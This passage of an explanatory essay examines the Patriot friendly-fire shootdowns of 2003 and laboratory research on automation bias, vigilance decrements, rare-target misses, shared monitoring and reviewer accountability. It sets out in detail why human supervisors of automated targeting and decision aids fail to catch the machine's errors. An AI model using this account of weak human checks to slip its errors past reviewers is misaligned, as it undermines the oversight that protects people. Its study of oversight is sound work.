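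The ministry's summary describes the crew launching the missile but does not specify the mode. CSET adds that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. So adding a human in the loop would not have been enough. The crew did query the transponder, but this was not an independent check, because Patriot already used the lack of a transponder reply as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles.

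### Why a rare error became a common one

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance. Its public summary (Defense Science Board, 2005) reports that Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during about 30 days of war, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

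At that ratio, even very accurate software produces alarms that are often wrong. If it mistook just one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would raise about nine false alarms, as many as there were real missiles. Patriot's actual record was better than that. Two wrong shootings in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,000. But US Patriot units fired on only 11 targets in the whole war, so those two shootings were 18% of their engagements. (These rates are rough, since some flights never came near a battery and others passed several.)

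A crew could therefore watch Patriot classify friendly aircraft correctly for weeks and still have good reason to doubt its next alarm. With calibrated trust, crews would have trusted the system most of the time but much less when it showed a threat, yet the Army had trained them to trust its alarms.

### The standby rule and the American F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to put their launchers on standby. Patriot could still track and classify objects in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement.

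On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated the batteries, wanted them only to prepare and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found White's jet, and the interceptor killed him.

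The table compares the standby rule with Patriot's two ordinary modes and with two later controls.

| Arrangement | What a person must do before a launch | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Approve the target | No launch |
| Automatic mode, launchers ready | Nothing | Launch |
| Automatic mode, launchers on standby | Ready a launcher | No launch |
| Weapon Safe, a later software feature | Approve the target | No launch |
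| Air Force authority | Get permission from the Air Force to engage | No launch |

When nobody acts, the standby rule looks as safe as semi-automatic mode, but the two differ in what a person approves. In semi-automatic mode, an operator decides whether to fire at one particular object on the screen. Under the standby rule, nobody had to make that decision, because the software treated a change in a launcher's status as permission to fire at whatever it had already classified as a threat.

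The rule also made caution a cause of the accident. Officers normally ready a launcher as a precaution, and a careful officer who sees a possible missile will want to do so early. But with the batteries in automatic mode, the order to ready a launcher was in effect the decision to fire. The tactical director either had not known that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten it under pressure, and he was at battalion headquarters, away from their control stations.

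The second look also added no new information. The director relied on reports from the batteries, which relied on radar data that contained a false track. If the same interference affected two batteries, the second battery's report of the same missile added almost nothing, though it may have looked like confirmation. The same was true of the dependent reviewers in the invented example.

Semi-automatic mode might not have saved White either, because an operator who believed a ballistic missile was seconds away could easily have approved the launch. But the mode would have kept the order to prepare separate from the order to fire, giving someone another chance to notice the mistake.

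Investigators disagreed with Hawley about who was to blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers that recommendation hindsight bias, and argues that the crews in both shootings did what the Army had trained them to do. But Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, although NBC News reported that its public summary gave no details. Both could be right if the units' habits had drifted from the written procedures. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the command took more than 20 months to release its findings. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

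### Moving the decision to the Air Force

Patriot units were already under the Air Force's operational control, but they could fire in self-defence without asking permission. After White's death, the Air Force removed that right, and batteries needed specific permission for every engagement.

The advantage of this check over the standby rule was that staff at the air operations centre, which coordinated the use of airspace, could know about friendly flights that a battery could not identify. This made the check independent in principle, but it depended on good communications, and the Defense Science Board found that the links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were poor. A battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone", and some had a weak connection even to their own battalion.

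Hawley writes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and that the Air Force's rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot had been effective against these missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight successful interceptions and one probable success against the nine missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Commanders also worried that Iraq might use chemical warheads. If the rule had applied from the first day, some of those missiles might have got through while a crew waited for an answer.

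Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, and Patriot units launched nothing else for the rest of the campaign. They therefore shot down no more friendly aircraft. This does not show that tighter control succeeded, because the rule was never tested in a situation where waiting could have led to deaths.

Requiring crews to ask permission before firing at aircraft, but not at missiles, would not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because Patriot had classified both as missiles. Crews usually have more time to ask when the target is an aircraft, but any rule that depends on the type of target relies on the same classification that humans are supposed to check.

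The Air Force still held the authority when Hawley wrote in 2017, almost 14 years later. The Army's later fixes had evidently not persuaded the Air Force to restore Patriot crews' earlier freedom, though there may be other reasons to keep control of the airspace in one place.

### Better identification and more operator control

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall, but it looked beyond the crews to explain the friendly-fire incidents. It found that the encrypted transponder system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already exposed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft also lacked a common picture of the sky. The board found that Patriot's software, displays and operating rules were much better suited to a heavy missile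 attack, which would require a largely automatic system, than to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

Its recommendations combined repairs to the transponder system, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control of Patriot. The British board concluded that a working transponder would have prevented both the wrong classification of the Tornado and the launch, so better identification would probably have saved the aircraft without relying on anyone's alertness. The head of the RAF's Strike Command asked for a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure and a check with a controller after each take-off. These measures would probably have helped White less, because the false track did not come from his aircraft.

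The Army asked its research laboratory for advice in 2004. Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air-defence branch, wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. It found two main causes, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to monitor the rest, with little thought for whether people could do that well. The crews also showed automation bias, which the team traced to years of decisions by developers, trainers and commanders.

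One result was Weapon Safe, a software feature that replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. It also prevents automatic launches, but an operator has to consent to each engagement. The operator is again making a decision about a target, which removes the problem that led to White's death. Hawley calls the feature a step back from full automation. It does not improve the information the operator relies on, and an incoming ballistic missile may leave little time to decide. The Armed Forces Journal article contains no figures on how many errors Weapon Safe has prevented. Hawley reports that each design change altered how crews used the system and so required more training, which somewhat surprised his team.

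The Army also added oversight to the chain of command that approves an engagement. It changed crew training to include situations like those of 2003 and to teach trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a target. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Trust had fallen closer to the level the system warranted, whereas the usual claim is that retraining raises trust.

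### Expertise against rote drills

Hawley's main complaint is that the Army changed the content of training without changing its length or method. The Army's board of inquiry had criticised the "rote drills" that crews practised before the war. Trainees repeated standard procedures until they could perform them correctly, and the Army then certified them as ready. Like the software, a crew trained only this way can handle situations that somebody foresaw but can fail in unfamiliar ones, which is when the software most needs a competent human check.

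He thought Patriot crews needed enough expertise in the system and in air combat to think critically about a confusing situation. He proposed "deliberate practice", in which experienced instructors give trainees hard cases that stretch their skills. Crews would learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely. This takes time, and research suggests that people need several years of full-time work in a demanding job just to become competent at it.

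The laboratory and the Army's air-defence school tested the idea with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, using new teaching modules, separate training equipment and expert instructors. The trial was meant to show what such training looked like, how well it worked and how soldiers received it. Hawley reports positive results on all three, but he gives no scores, number of participants or comparison group. His article also does not establish whether the training would have reduced wrong shootings, which are too rare for a short trial to measure.

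Units gained the right to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army showed little interest in the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. By 2017, Hawley reported that neither individual nor unit training had grown much longer. Most of the changes were additions to old courses.

The Army's personnel system made this worse by routinely moving soldiers to new posts before they had spent enough time at the controls to become proficient. Two wars added to the turnover for a while, but much of it came from normal administration. Longer courses alone would not solve this, because units would still keep losing their experienced operators.

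Operational tests suggest that the weakness persisted. Hawley writes that errors of the kind seen in 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially in unscripted situations that crews had not trained for. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's test director, supported part of this account. After a user test that Hawley cites in his 2011 article, Gilmore concluded that Patriot had become so complex that it required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

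These tests are the closest thing to evidence on whether the fixes worked, and they are discouraging. But Hawley gives no error counts from before and after the changes, so errors may have become much less common even though some still occurred. Testers also deliberately created difficult situations, which makes errors more common than in ordinary service. Hawley is not a neutral observer either, since he had predicted the accidents, helped design some of the remedies and argued for training reforms that the Army mostly declined. However, the Army's board, the Defense Science Board and Gilmore each agreed with him about some part of the problem.

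### Doubts about human supervision

Hawley's confidence in training seems to have declined. In 2011 he presented expertise as the remedy the Army had failed to adopt. In 2017 he still wanted it, but he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" could mean for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. People are poor at staying alert through long periods in which nothing happens, and are then slow to understand an emergency when it comes. Hawley concluded that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

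Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for systems like Patriot, which are too automated for people to control closely and not reliable enough to work alone. An official rule that a human must be in control does little to solve this problem. Air and missile defences had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials could consider the requirement met when there was "a warm body at the system's control station."

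Even so, he wants the Army to keep automatic mode. If an enemy fired many ballistic missiles at once, operators who insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed. People could then die because operators trusted the system too little, as they did in 2003 because operators trusted it too much. He recommends matching the amount of automation to the situation, which again requires crews who know the system well enough to judge when the situation has changed.

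On March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM did not name the weapon and said the cause was under investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still listed the losses only as friendly fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident suspected a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Without an official finding on the cause, the incident can't be used as evidence for or against Patriot's fixes.

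## Experiments on people monitoring automated aids

Laboratory researchers give people an automated aid, make it fail on purpose and count how often anyone notices. These experiments measure how often people catch failures, a figure missing from the military record. Researchers can also change one factor and repeat the test, which the officers who investigated the Vincennes and Patriot shootings could not do. Most of the results count against the belief that a person watching a machine will stop its mistakes.

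### Bainbridge's argument

Five years before the Vincennes incident, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why monitoring a machine might be a bad job for a person. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the rest, which in practice means monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

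Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without use, and the operator needs them most when something has already gone wrong. The operator also hasn't been following events closely. Bainbridge noted that workers in plants with manual control might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has much less time, such as the minute or so that the Patriot crew had before it shot down the Tornado.

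A deeper problem with monitoring is that an organisation installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, then asks a person to review its decisions. If the computer considers more factors than the reviewer can follow, the reviewer can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called reviewing such decisions "an impossible task". The argument is weaker when the reviewer knows something the computer doesn't, such as which street holds a market on Fridays, and strongest when the reviewer sees only the computer's inputs and has less time to think about them.

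Bainbridge also doubted some of the obvious remedies. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Artificial failures would keep operators busy, but the operators would stop trusting the system. Designers could make the computer decide in a way and at a speed that a person can follow, but this may give up some of the efficiency that justified buying it. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

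*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Bainbridge did not want to remove the operator. One reason she gives for keeping people involved is that the public will not accept high-risk systems without them. This reason is about trust, and it would hold even if the operators caught no problems.

### Long watches and rare targets

Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. The claim came from Norman Mackworth's tests of British servicemen in the 1940s. They watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about one jump in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that. Performance got worse, but "impossible"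 is too strong because they still caught most of the jumps.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in a short task. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects, in a search task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

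Some of those misses were hasty key presses, which people corrected in a later experiment when the researchers let them. But the effect also appears among experts doing their jobs. Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

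A reviewer looking for a targeting system's mistakes is also looking for something rare. In the invented example, 20 of the 1,000 proposed targets were wrong, or one in 50. If engineers retrain the model and halve its errors, the remaining ones become harder to catch simply because the reviewer sees them less often.

This does not mean the retraining was pointless. Multiplying Wolfe's miss rates by how often a tool was present gives the number of missed tools per 100 images:

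| Images containing a tool | Share of tools missed | Missed tools per 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3 |

The catch rate fell at each step, and so did the number of tools that got through. If reviewers of machine output behave like Wolfe's volunteers, a more accurate model still leads to fewer wrong strikes, though the improvement is smaller than the model's error rate suggests. Retraining would make things worse only if the catch rate fell much faster than this. For that to happen, reviewers would have to respond to the machine's reliability as well as to the rarity of its mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do.

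### Steady and changing reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 people on a simple PC flight simulator. The participants steered by hand, managed fuel, and had to notice any system malfunctions that an automated monitoring routine missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, throughout four 30-minute sessions. For others, its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

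After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine stayed constant were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine kept changing. Parasuraman and his co-authors called this the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

When the participants had only the monitoring to do, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So automation alone did not cause the complacency, which appeared when people had other work competing for their attention, as the captain of the Vincennes did while fighting gunboats. The result also suggests that Bainbridge's pessimism about pure monitoring does not apply to every task, although a 30-minute session is far shorter than a night watching for missiles.

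A 2016 review of automation bias research by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found the same pattern. People made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, according to a passage quoted in a 2026 paper by Kahn and colleagues. Kahn and colleagues conclude that, paradoxically, higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely.

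The comparison does not quite establish that. An aid that is always good differs from one that is sometimes good and sometimes bad in both average accuracy and steadiness. In the 1993 experiments, some of the people with a steady aid had one that was steadily poor, so steadiness seems to matter by itself. A varying aid also shows people plenty of failures, which reminds them to check. Automation-bias errors are also only part of the total. A very accurate aid gives people fewer chances to make them, so people can fall for a larger share of its mistakes and still make fewer mistakes overall.

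Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported a more direct test. Professional recruiters assessed job applicants with either a better or a worse AI tool, and those with the worse tool did better. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins doubted that the result would replicate. On a measure that used the recruiters' confidence, the difference was only just statistically significant, and only with further controls in the analysis. The recruiters had also read different descriptions of their tools, and the better tool's description said that it had been performing very well. If the descriptions caused the difference, the experiment would show the effect of what an organisation tells its staff about a tool more than the effect of the tool's accuracy.

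Steadiness also matters when a good system slowly becomes a bad one with no warning on the screen, for instance because an enemy changes its vehicles and the model's training images go out of date. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* measured how much reliability an aid had to lose, over a given period of monitoring, before people reported that it was failing. Earlier studies had mostly examined whether and when people notice. A measured threshold is more useful to a military because smaller losses can continue without operators reporting them.

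### An imperfect aid compared with no aid

All of these experiments gave every participant automation, but testing whether automation itself makes people miss things requires a group without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without automation. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the detailed figures.

Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. The eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long, included 100 such events. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another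 six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the map and gauges were always right.

| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave the wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

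(Skitka does not give the "about 6" separately. It is what remains after subtracting the group's other scores from its total.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Both groups watched the same instruments and did the same joystick task, so tiredness or task difficulty cannot explain the gap. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct answer was on the same screen. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and almost a quarter followed all six.

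Over all 100 events, the students with the imperfect aid did better than those without automation by five events. The aid improved their results on 11 events and worsened them on about six. The published abstract's claim that people without automation outperformed people with an imperfect aid is true only of the events where the aid failed.

The trade is worthwhile if all errors are equally bad, but the students were better off without the aid if an error on the events where it failed is more than about 1.8 times as bad as any other error. In targeting, a wrong strike and a missed target are rarely equally bad.

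By the same figures, the human check added almost nothing to the total score. An aid that carried out its own instructions without a student would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, and the students with the aid handled 88.7. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 failures, or nearly half, but they also failed on five of the 88 events where it had told them the right thing to do. Counting only the errors they caught would have made the check look much more valuable.

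On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. Someone who measured their trust with a questionnaire would have concluded that they trusted the aid too little, even though they relied on it too much.

Students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors, perhaps because they were suspicious and checked it, or because checking had shown them more of its faults. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The aid also did not free up attention for other work. Students who had it found the session just as difficult as those without it and were no better with the joystick.

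Undergraduates with a few minutes' practice and nothing at stake are a poor substitute for a targeting cell, and reading a gauge is much easier than identifying a building. Trained officers might catch more of an aid's errors than the students did, because they have stronger reasons to check. But they might also catch fewer, because the students could settle any doubt by glancing at an instrument that was always right, and an officer looking at a blurred image seldom has anything like that to consult.

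### Advising, asking and acting

Skitka's students were in the loop, because the aid could not press the buttons itself. Researchers call this "management by consent" and call having a human on the loop "management by exception."

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, studied automation for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. In her simulation, one screen showed missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar showing each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. Another screen helped the controller decide which missile to send to a new target. A test with a simple version of the decision aid showed a potential for automation bias, and higher levels of automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

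Cummings's clearest finding about vetoes comes from a different simulation, in which operators supervised several drones at once and received different amounts of scheduling help. Operators whose software acted unless they vetoed it showed evidence of automation bias. This supports keeping a human in the loop for such tasks, but it does not show that asking for consent eliminates the bias, since Skitka's students were in the loop and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

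Time pressure is the usual reason for moving from consent to veto. In a separate simulation of Tomahawk strike planning, people used the automation significantly more often when short of time, but they did not significantly change how they solved the problem. Relying on the software more often is a mistake if the software is wrong in exactly the situations that are urgent, as Patriot was in 2003.

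In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as software takes on later steps of a task (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) or does more of the work within a step. With more automation, routine performance improved and, less consistently, workload fell. When the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well.

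The harm was most likely once a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. If a display marks a building as a possible weapons store, the officer still has to work out what to do, but if a system recommends striking the building, the officer may never work that out independently. The displays that the Navy developed after the Vincennes were the safer kind, since they organised the evidence about an aircraft and left the decision to the officers. Software that produces a ranked list of targets is the riskier kind, even when a person approves every strike.

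Onnasch and colleagues compared patterns of statistical significance across different experiments, so their analysis indicates the direction of the effect but cannot predict how many more errors a particular system would cause. It does explain how a military can sincerely report that a new system works well. Exercises and ordinary operations are mostly routine, and routine performance improves. Performance gets worse only when the system fails, which may happen too rarely to show up in a short trial.

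### Professionals and newer systems

Some experiments have tested doctors and other prescribers with software they might actually use. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested a system that warns about unsafe prescriptions. When the system was right, prescribing errors fell dramatically. When it failed to warn, participants overlooked errors, and when it gave a wrong warning, some of them acted on it. The researchers had expected complex cases and interruptions to make this worse, but neither did. Competing work had mattered a great deal in the 1993 flight simulator, but the two findings may not conflict, because an interruption ends while steering an aircraft is continuous.

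Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi studied how the errors arise. Judging by viewing times, people with a prescribing aid checked the safety of their prescriptions less than people without one, and when the aid was wrong, less checking was associated with more errors. Other experiments on automated aids found that people sometimes look at information that contradicts the aid but discount it or don't take it in.

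People may also rely on an aid most when they are least able to judge it. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 laboratory study, participants classified shapes with a reliable aid, an unreliable one or none. They were more likely to seek help on difficult items, and it influenced them more there. Valid advice made them more efficient, but unreliable advice could reduce their efficiency. The gain on difficult items was less apparent when the researchers mixed the types of aid at random than when people used one type at a time. Classifying shapes differs greatly from studying drone footage, but an analyst would also want help with a difficult item such as a blurred image.

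Automation bias does not make professionals less accurate with an aid than without one. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, or fewer than two scans in every hundred. Total errors fell by about nine in every hundred, so a hospital that dropped the AI to eliminate automation bias would have made its patients worse off.

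In five experiments on matching photographs of faces, people saw the decisions of a simulated recognition system that was more than 90% accurate. This improved their accuracy, but they consistently did worse than the system did alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often left its mistakes standing. This happened even when the system failed only on easy pairs, which people otherwise matched correctly more than 89% of the time. Participants had no information beyond the photographs, so the experiments don't show how much a reviewer could add with a separate source, such as a current record of what a building is used for.

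Expertise does not seem to be enough protection. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That does not rule out a reduction, and in another of Skitka's experiments one kind of training did reduce one kind of error.

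## Experiments on stronger checks and better training

The experiment in which training reduced one kind of error also tested two simpler remedies, a second crew member and an on-screen reminder. Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs on the same flight task as before. The aid again failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other work.

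On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and neither figure differed significantly between pairs and students working alone. Half of the students also saw "Verify" beside every instruction, which had no measurable effect. Skitka mentions a companion study at NASA in which automation bias persisted among pilots flying in two-person crews, although that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

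Skitka counted errors but not how often each person looked at the instruments. Both members of a pair may have checked carefully and made the same mistake, or neither may have checked much because each relied on the other. Better information can help in the first case but not in the second.

### Sharing a check

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task because others share it. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), using 36 people in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Alongside two other tasks, participants had to check each diagnosis an automated system made of the plant by clicking on two readings. The system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes, all of them correct, though participants believed it could fail. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation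 was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. Two partners together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone, although with 36 participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Two people who each checked 112 diagnoses independently would have covered about 137, and two who each checked 85 would have covered about 120. The pairs' total was close to the lower figure, so reduced effort explains why they fell short of 137. This weakness differs from the dependence in the invented example, where a second reviewer tries just as hard and still misses the same errors.

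Adding more people could make a crew less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. A crew of two or three is still more reliable than one person, but as the crew grows, it eventually becomes less reliable than one person.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments on shared monitoring. People who shared the task and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. Other participants shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards, which prevented this loss. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did.

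In those experiments both partners worked at the same time, whereas a proposed target is more likely to pass from one reviewer to the next. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested checks done in sequence. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which was hard to tell from the letter F and appeared in one image in ten. In one experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had found. In the other, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but were scripted by Cymek. These marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the images, after which the nine remaining Es were left unmarked.

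| | Targets found by one person | Targets found by two | False alarms by one person | False alarms by two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result hidden | 40% | 71% | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| First result visible | 36% | 67% | 1.6 | 4.3 |

(False alarms are per 320 images. When the first result was visible, the shares of targets found come from the last quarter of the images, the only part where the second inspector could add anything.)

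Adding a second person was clearly worthwhile here, although false alarms roughly doubled or more. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's results, a pair found about 11 more of the 36 targets than one person did, with one or two more false alarms. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors who knew a colleague would see their work. These second inspectors still found almost as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone.

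The contrast with the chemical plant may be partly due to the difficulty of the task. A partner seemed unnecessary in the plant because a diligent person could check every diagnosis without help, whereas nobody could expect to find every E. Workload may matter too. In an earlier experiment with several jobs at once, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results checked considerably less, though the pairs still found more defects than individuals did. An operations room during an attack is more like that experiment than like a quiet session with one task.

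Every E that appeared could be found. Different people overlook different letters, so a second look helps. A second look would help much less if the image were misleading or a database still listed a building's old use.

A reviewer's partner may also be a machine. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* describes an experiment in which people who inspected products after seeing a robot's work found fewer defects than people who worked without it. Linda Onnasch, one of the researchers, expected a larger drop in performance during long, routine shifts with little feedback. However, the participants never worked directly with the robot, and they knew researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful than on an ordinary shift.

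### Making reviewers answerable

Expecting personal feedback is a mild form of accountability. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested stronger forms in an experiment published in 2000. Students made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. General accountability was enough to help, at least on a task where good performance largely meant responding correctly to events. Telling an officer that he or she is responsible for a strike sets a less definite standard.

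The benefit did not carry over to professionals in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Holding them accountable did not significantly change their performance, possibly because professional pilots already feel responsible for their passengers, so an experimenter's instructions add little. When the researchers analysed the results afterwards, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were significantly more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But careful people may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable, so the finding does not show that a commander could produce the same care by assigning responsibility.

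The pilots also tended to "remember" signs that they had expected but that had not been there, much as the crew of the Vincennes remembered a descending aircraft. Reviewers may also sincerely misremember what they did, so an organisation that wants to hold them to account needs a record of what they opened and when.

Requiring a more senior officer's signature resembles the accountability that failed to change the pilots' behaviour more than the individual feedback that worked in Berlin. A military could log each reviewer's checks and insert known errors to measure how many each person catches. Learning whether a real strike hit the right target may take weeks, if it is possible at all. If the military punishes reviewers for approving a wrong target but not for rejecting a valid one, their safest choice is to reject anything doubtful, even when the strike would have protected people.

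### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees an AI's conclusion first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested whether changing the order would help. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. In one arrangement they saw the AI's findings from the start, and in the other they recorded a provisional answer before seeing them.

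Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first took no extra time, which removes a common objection. But the radiologists resisted good advice along with bad, which looks more like a shift from automation bias towards algorithm aversion than like calibrated trust.

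A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues was more encouraging. Its 199 participants made decisions with AI advice, and some used designs that made them think before accepting it. In one design, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation to the AI's advice did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This counts against the belief that better checks also raise trust, since users may prefer a system that lets them make more mistakes.

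Cymek's letter-search experiment suggests that the first inspector's answer does not always need to be hidden, because pairs found about as much when the second inspector could see it. But the first inspector's marks only pointed to places in an image, so the second inspector still had to search the rest. The result may not apply to targeting recommendations, which answer the whole question.

It is also hard to hide the machine's answer from a reviewer whose task is to approve or reject it. An analyst who is shown one building and asked "Is this a weapons store?" already knows what the software concluded. A unit could instead ask the analyst to describe several buildings, only one of which the software proposed, and then compare the answers. That would make the check more independent but multiply the work.

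### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Instructors usually warn people that a system can fail, but another group of Berlin researchers let trainees experience failures. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could open the underlying readings to check the aid.

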